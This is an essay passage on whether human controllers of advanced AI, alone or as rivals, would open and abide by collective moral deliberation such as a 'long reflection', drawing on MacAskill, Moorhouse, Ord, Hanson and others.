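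MacAskill and Moorhouse say a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay thought a dictator would do good anyway, because good AI advice would show him what is truly valuable and he would then want to bring it about. They see problems with both steps. If believing that something is right makes a person want to do it, he has a reason to avoid arguments that would make him give up his present aims. If it doesn't, he could learn the truth and carry on as before. They also suspect that people today would mostly find open-ended moral reflection senseless, expect it to leave their views unchanged, or see the self it produced as undesirably alien. Someone who strongly disliked that self's suggestions probably wouldn't follow them.

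Goldstein and Salib reply to the worry that people will avoid open exchange by arguing that this makes it harder to spread their beliefs. A prophet who retreats to the desert keeps his beliefs but may die without followers, while one who preaches to everybody wins converts but risks being converted himself. Over time, open exchange should win, provided that better arguments spread more easily than merely catchy ones. But this depends on competition, because a controller without rivals could avoid open exchange indefinitely and lose nothing.

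Isolation might also make him a worse judge. In Wiblin's (2026) interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, MacAskill said that people tend to improve their values by dealing with others, so someone with total power is less likely to do so. He also thinks the struggle for power favours people of bad character, and gave Stalin, Hitler and Mao as examples. An AI adviser could provide some of the missing disagreement. In 80,000 Hours' full transcript, MacAskill distinguishes a system that works out what a person wants at that moment from one that helps them reflect on their values. The single controller would choose between the two, and politicians tend to pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them only how to carry it out.

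Almost everything therefore depends on who the controller is. Someone like Bhutan's king might open deliberation, and nobody could make anyone else do so.

### Several rivals who want allies

Suppose five governments or companies control AI systems of similar strength, and each wants allies against the others. Rivalry and the need for cooperation return, and rivals can punish mistakes and broken promises.

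MacAskill thinks people outside the negotiations would get some protection if several democracies wrote a constitution for their AI systems together. He told Wiblin that any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the move to superintelligence, but that five are unlikely to all do so. Each would want the constitution to forbid the systems from helping any member's leaders seize power at home. That rule would protect citizens even if the negotiators were thinking only of one another.

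Rivals also have reason to find out what others value, because it helps them find trades. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which most people want a pleasant, familiar utopia and a small minority wants as much happiness as possible anywhere in the universe. If the majority takes the Milky Way and the minority takes the other galaxies, both get nearly everything they want. Superintelligent negotiators could find many more such deals, and better contracts could stop people from breaking the deals. Each side would have to listen closely to the other, and the result would reflect both sets of values.

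The trade has three weaknesses from the public's point of view. First, people who own nothing have nothing to offer. Second, MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves count concentrated power as a major obstacle, because a small group may not include anyone with the right moral view. Third, a party can gain by making threats, which work best against the people who care most about others. For example, someone indifferent to animals could threaten to mistreat many of them unless a person who cares about animals hands over resources.

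Five controllers are also too few to make funding shared goods worthwhile. If they coordinate, each dollar that one of them gives up puts five dollars into the shared good, so they will fund it only if each values a dollar spent on his private projects less than five times as much as a dollar spent on the shared good. Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor think that ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible. At those ratios, five rivals would behave much like one dictator, and would need to admit thousands or millions of others before sharing became worthwhile.

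People who already hold power would have no selfish reason to admit newcomers to deliberation. Newcomers would need resources of their own to contribute, and a controller who gave away his own share to provide them would lose control over far more than he gained. The model explains why spreading power widely would be good for nearly everyone, but it doesn't explain why the people who hold power would do so.

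The public's best chance in this case is that at least one of the five still has to win elections. Its leaders would have to defend their position at home, and might demand wider participation abroad because they expected to benefit from it. Voters would then have a say through their formal power, even after losing the ability to strike or revolt. If none of the five answered to voters, the rivals could settle matters among themselves and exclude everyone else.

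Competition also leaves little time to deliberate. The rivalry that keeps controllers in check also gives them a reason to hurry, since one who pauses may fall behind one who doesn't. They could agree to wait, but they would need a way to check that nobody was cheating. MacAskill and Moorhouse raise another problem with delay. People with ordinary wants might settle now for a comfortable life and leave the distant galaxies to others, but once they are all rich, the galaxies may be the only thing they still want. A bargain over the far future may therefore be easier to strike before the controllers become enormously wealthy.

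### What writers on the long reflection expect of the powerful

Ord's book largely sets the problem aside. In a passage quoted in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (Hanson, 2021), Ord imagines humanity as one coherent agent and asks what all humans would do if they were well enough coordinated and had humanity's long-term interest at heart. This is a reasonable way to work out what would be wise, but it leaves out the person who already has what he wants and would have to share it.

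People who write about viatopia, MacAskill's intermediate society on track for a near-best future, pay more attention to winning support. *Why viatopia is important* argues that it is a politically feasible first step towards a full reflection. The post also describes MacAskill's suggestion for reaching it, a global constitutional convention that could extend its sittings whenever it found more to consider. *Viatopia and Buy-In* expects the idea to appeal to AI companies, governments and the public, and suggests that the companies might already agree with principles such as doing the most good and preventing existential catastrophe. But companies can easily agree with these principles while the discussion is hypothetical, and would show how much they meant it only when a conclusion went against their interests.

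MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt moral motivation more than the other proponents do. They think most people want particular things, including power, and aren't especially interested in finding out what is good and pursuing it. They put more hope in a minority who do care and who trade with everyone else. Arguments of this kind have raised MacAskill's estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

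Hanson thinks the plan is a mistake. He argues that many small choices add up within a few decades to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require coordination so strong and intrusive that it would deserve the name "world government". He expects that people would grow used to a static society and come to think it ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. He quotes Felix Stocker, who asks why people who had managed to do philosophy together for 10,000 years would ever want to stop.

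This is meant as a warning, but it also describes a motive. If the world were put on hold for a long reflection, the people in charge would stay in charge until it ended. They could welcome the discussion, and intend never to finish it, because it would give them a respectable reason to forbid their rivals' projects and postpone any transfer of power.

In the comments on Dai's piece, Ord replies that Hanson attacks a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill has proposed a ban on all new technology. They want to delay only radical steps, such as superintelligence or settling the galaxy, until people know that the risk is low or can't be avoided. He doesn't think the process should have a formal structure, because philosophy has progressed for three thousand years without one and adding one might increase the chance of getting stuck. Controllers would give up much less under this plan, and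 it would be harder to use as a pretext for ruling the world. But an informal process also has no list of members and no date by which anyone in power must respond, so controllers could count as taking part while doing as they pleased.

### Would the result bind anyone?

A motive may be strong enough to make controllers open a discussion but too weak to make them obey the result. This is plainly true of controllers who expect to win, because their reason for taking part disappears when they start to lose. It is probably also true of those who want to look legitimate. It is less true of those who need allies, since an ally who can leave can insist on being included and on having the result followed. Rulers who act on principle may or may not give up the power to decide. Bhutan's king supported a constitution that lets parliament remove a king, but another ruler might sincerely believe in listening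 to his people and still keep that power for himself.

Deliberation can also take effect through a vote. In 2016 and 2017, an assembly of 99 Irish citizens, chaired by a judge, discussed the country's constitutional ban on abortion and recommended ending it. The government held a referendum in May 2018, and 66% voted to remove the ban. Nobody had to trust politicians to follow the assembly's advice, because only voters could change the constitution. A similar arrangement could make deliberation about AI effective, but only in countries where controllers still accept the result of a vote.

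Even without a vote to enforce it, a weak motive could be enough for controllers to give up a small share of their resources. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that many moral views could be almost fully satisfied with a small fraction of the universe's resources. A controller who cared a little about such views could hand over that fraction early and barely notice. This would do nothing for people whose values concern what happens everywhere, such as those who want no digital mind to be mistreated in any galaxy.

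Controllers could also promise to wait for deliberation without promising to obey its result. They might agree not to launch settlements or build a more powerful AI system until others had been heard, and rivals could watch for violations. Waiting would keep the question open even if the first discussion failed. Goldstein and Salib give a reason to prefer this to obedience. If a superintelligent system did millions of years of moral thinking in an hour and reached a conclusion that most people rejected, it would be illiberal to force them to accept it. They would let the system argue its case in public like anyone else, although they suspect it might struggle to persuade people.

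The best time to agree on a binding rule is before anyone knows whom it will favour. Rivals who can't predict the result might accept one as insurance, for the same reason that competing elites sometimes write constitutions that protect whoever loses. A single controller isn't uncertain about who will hold power. If his AI systems could also accurately forecast the outcome of deliberation, he would know whether he was giving anything up before he agreed to be bound.
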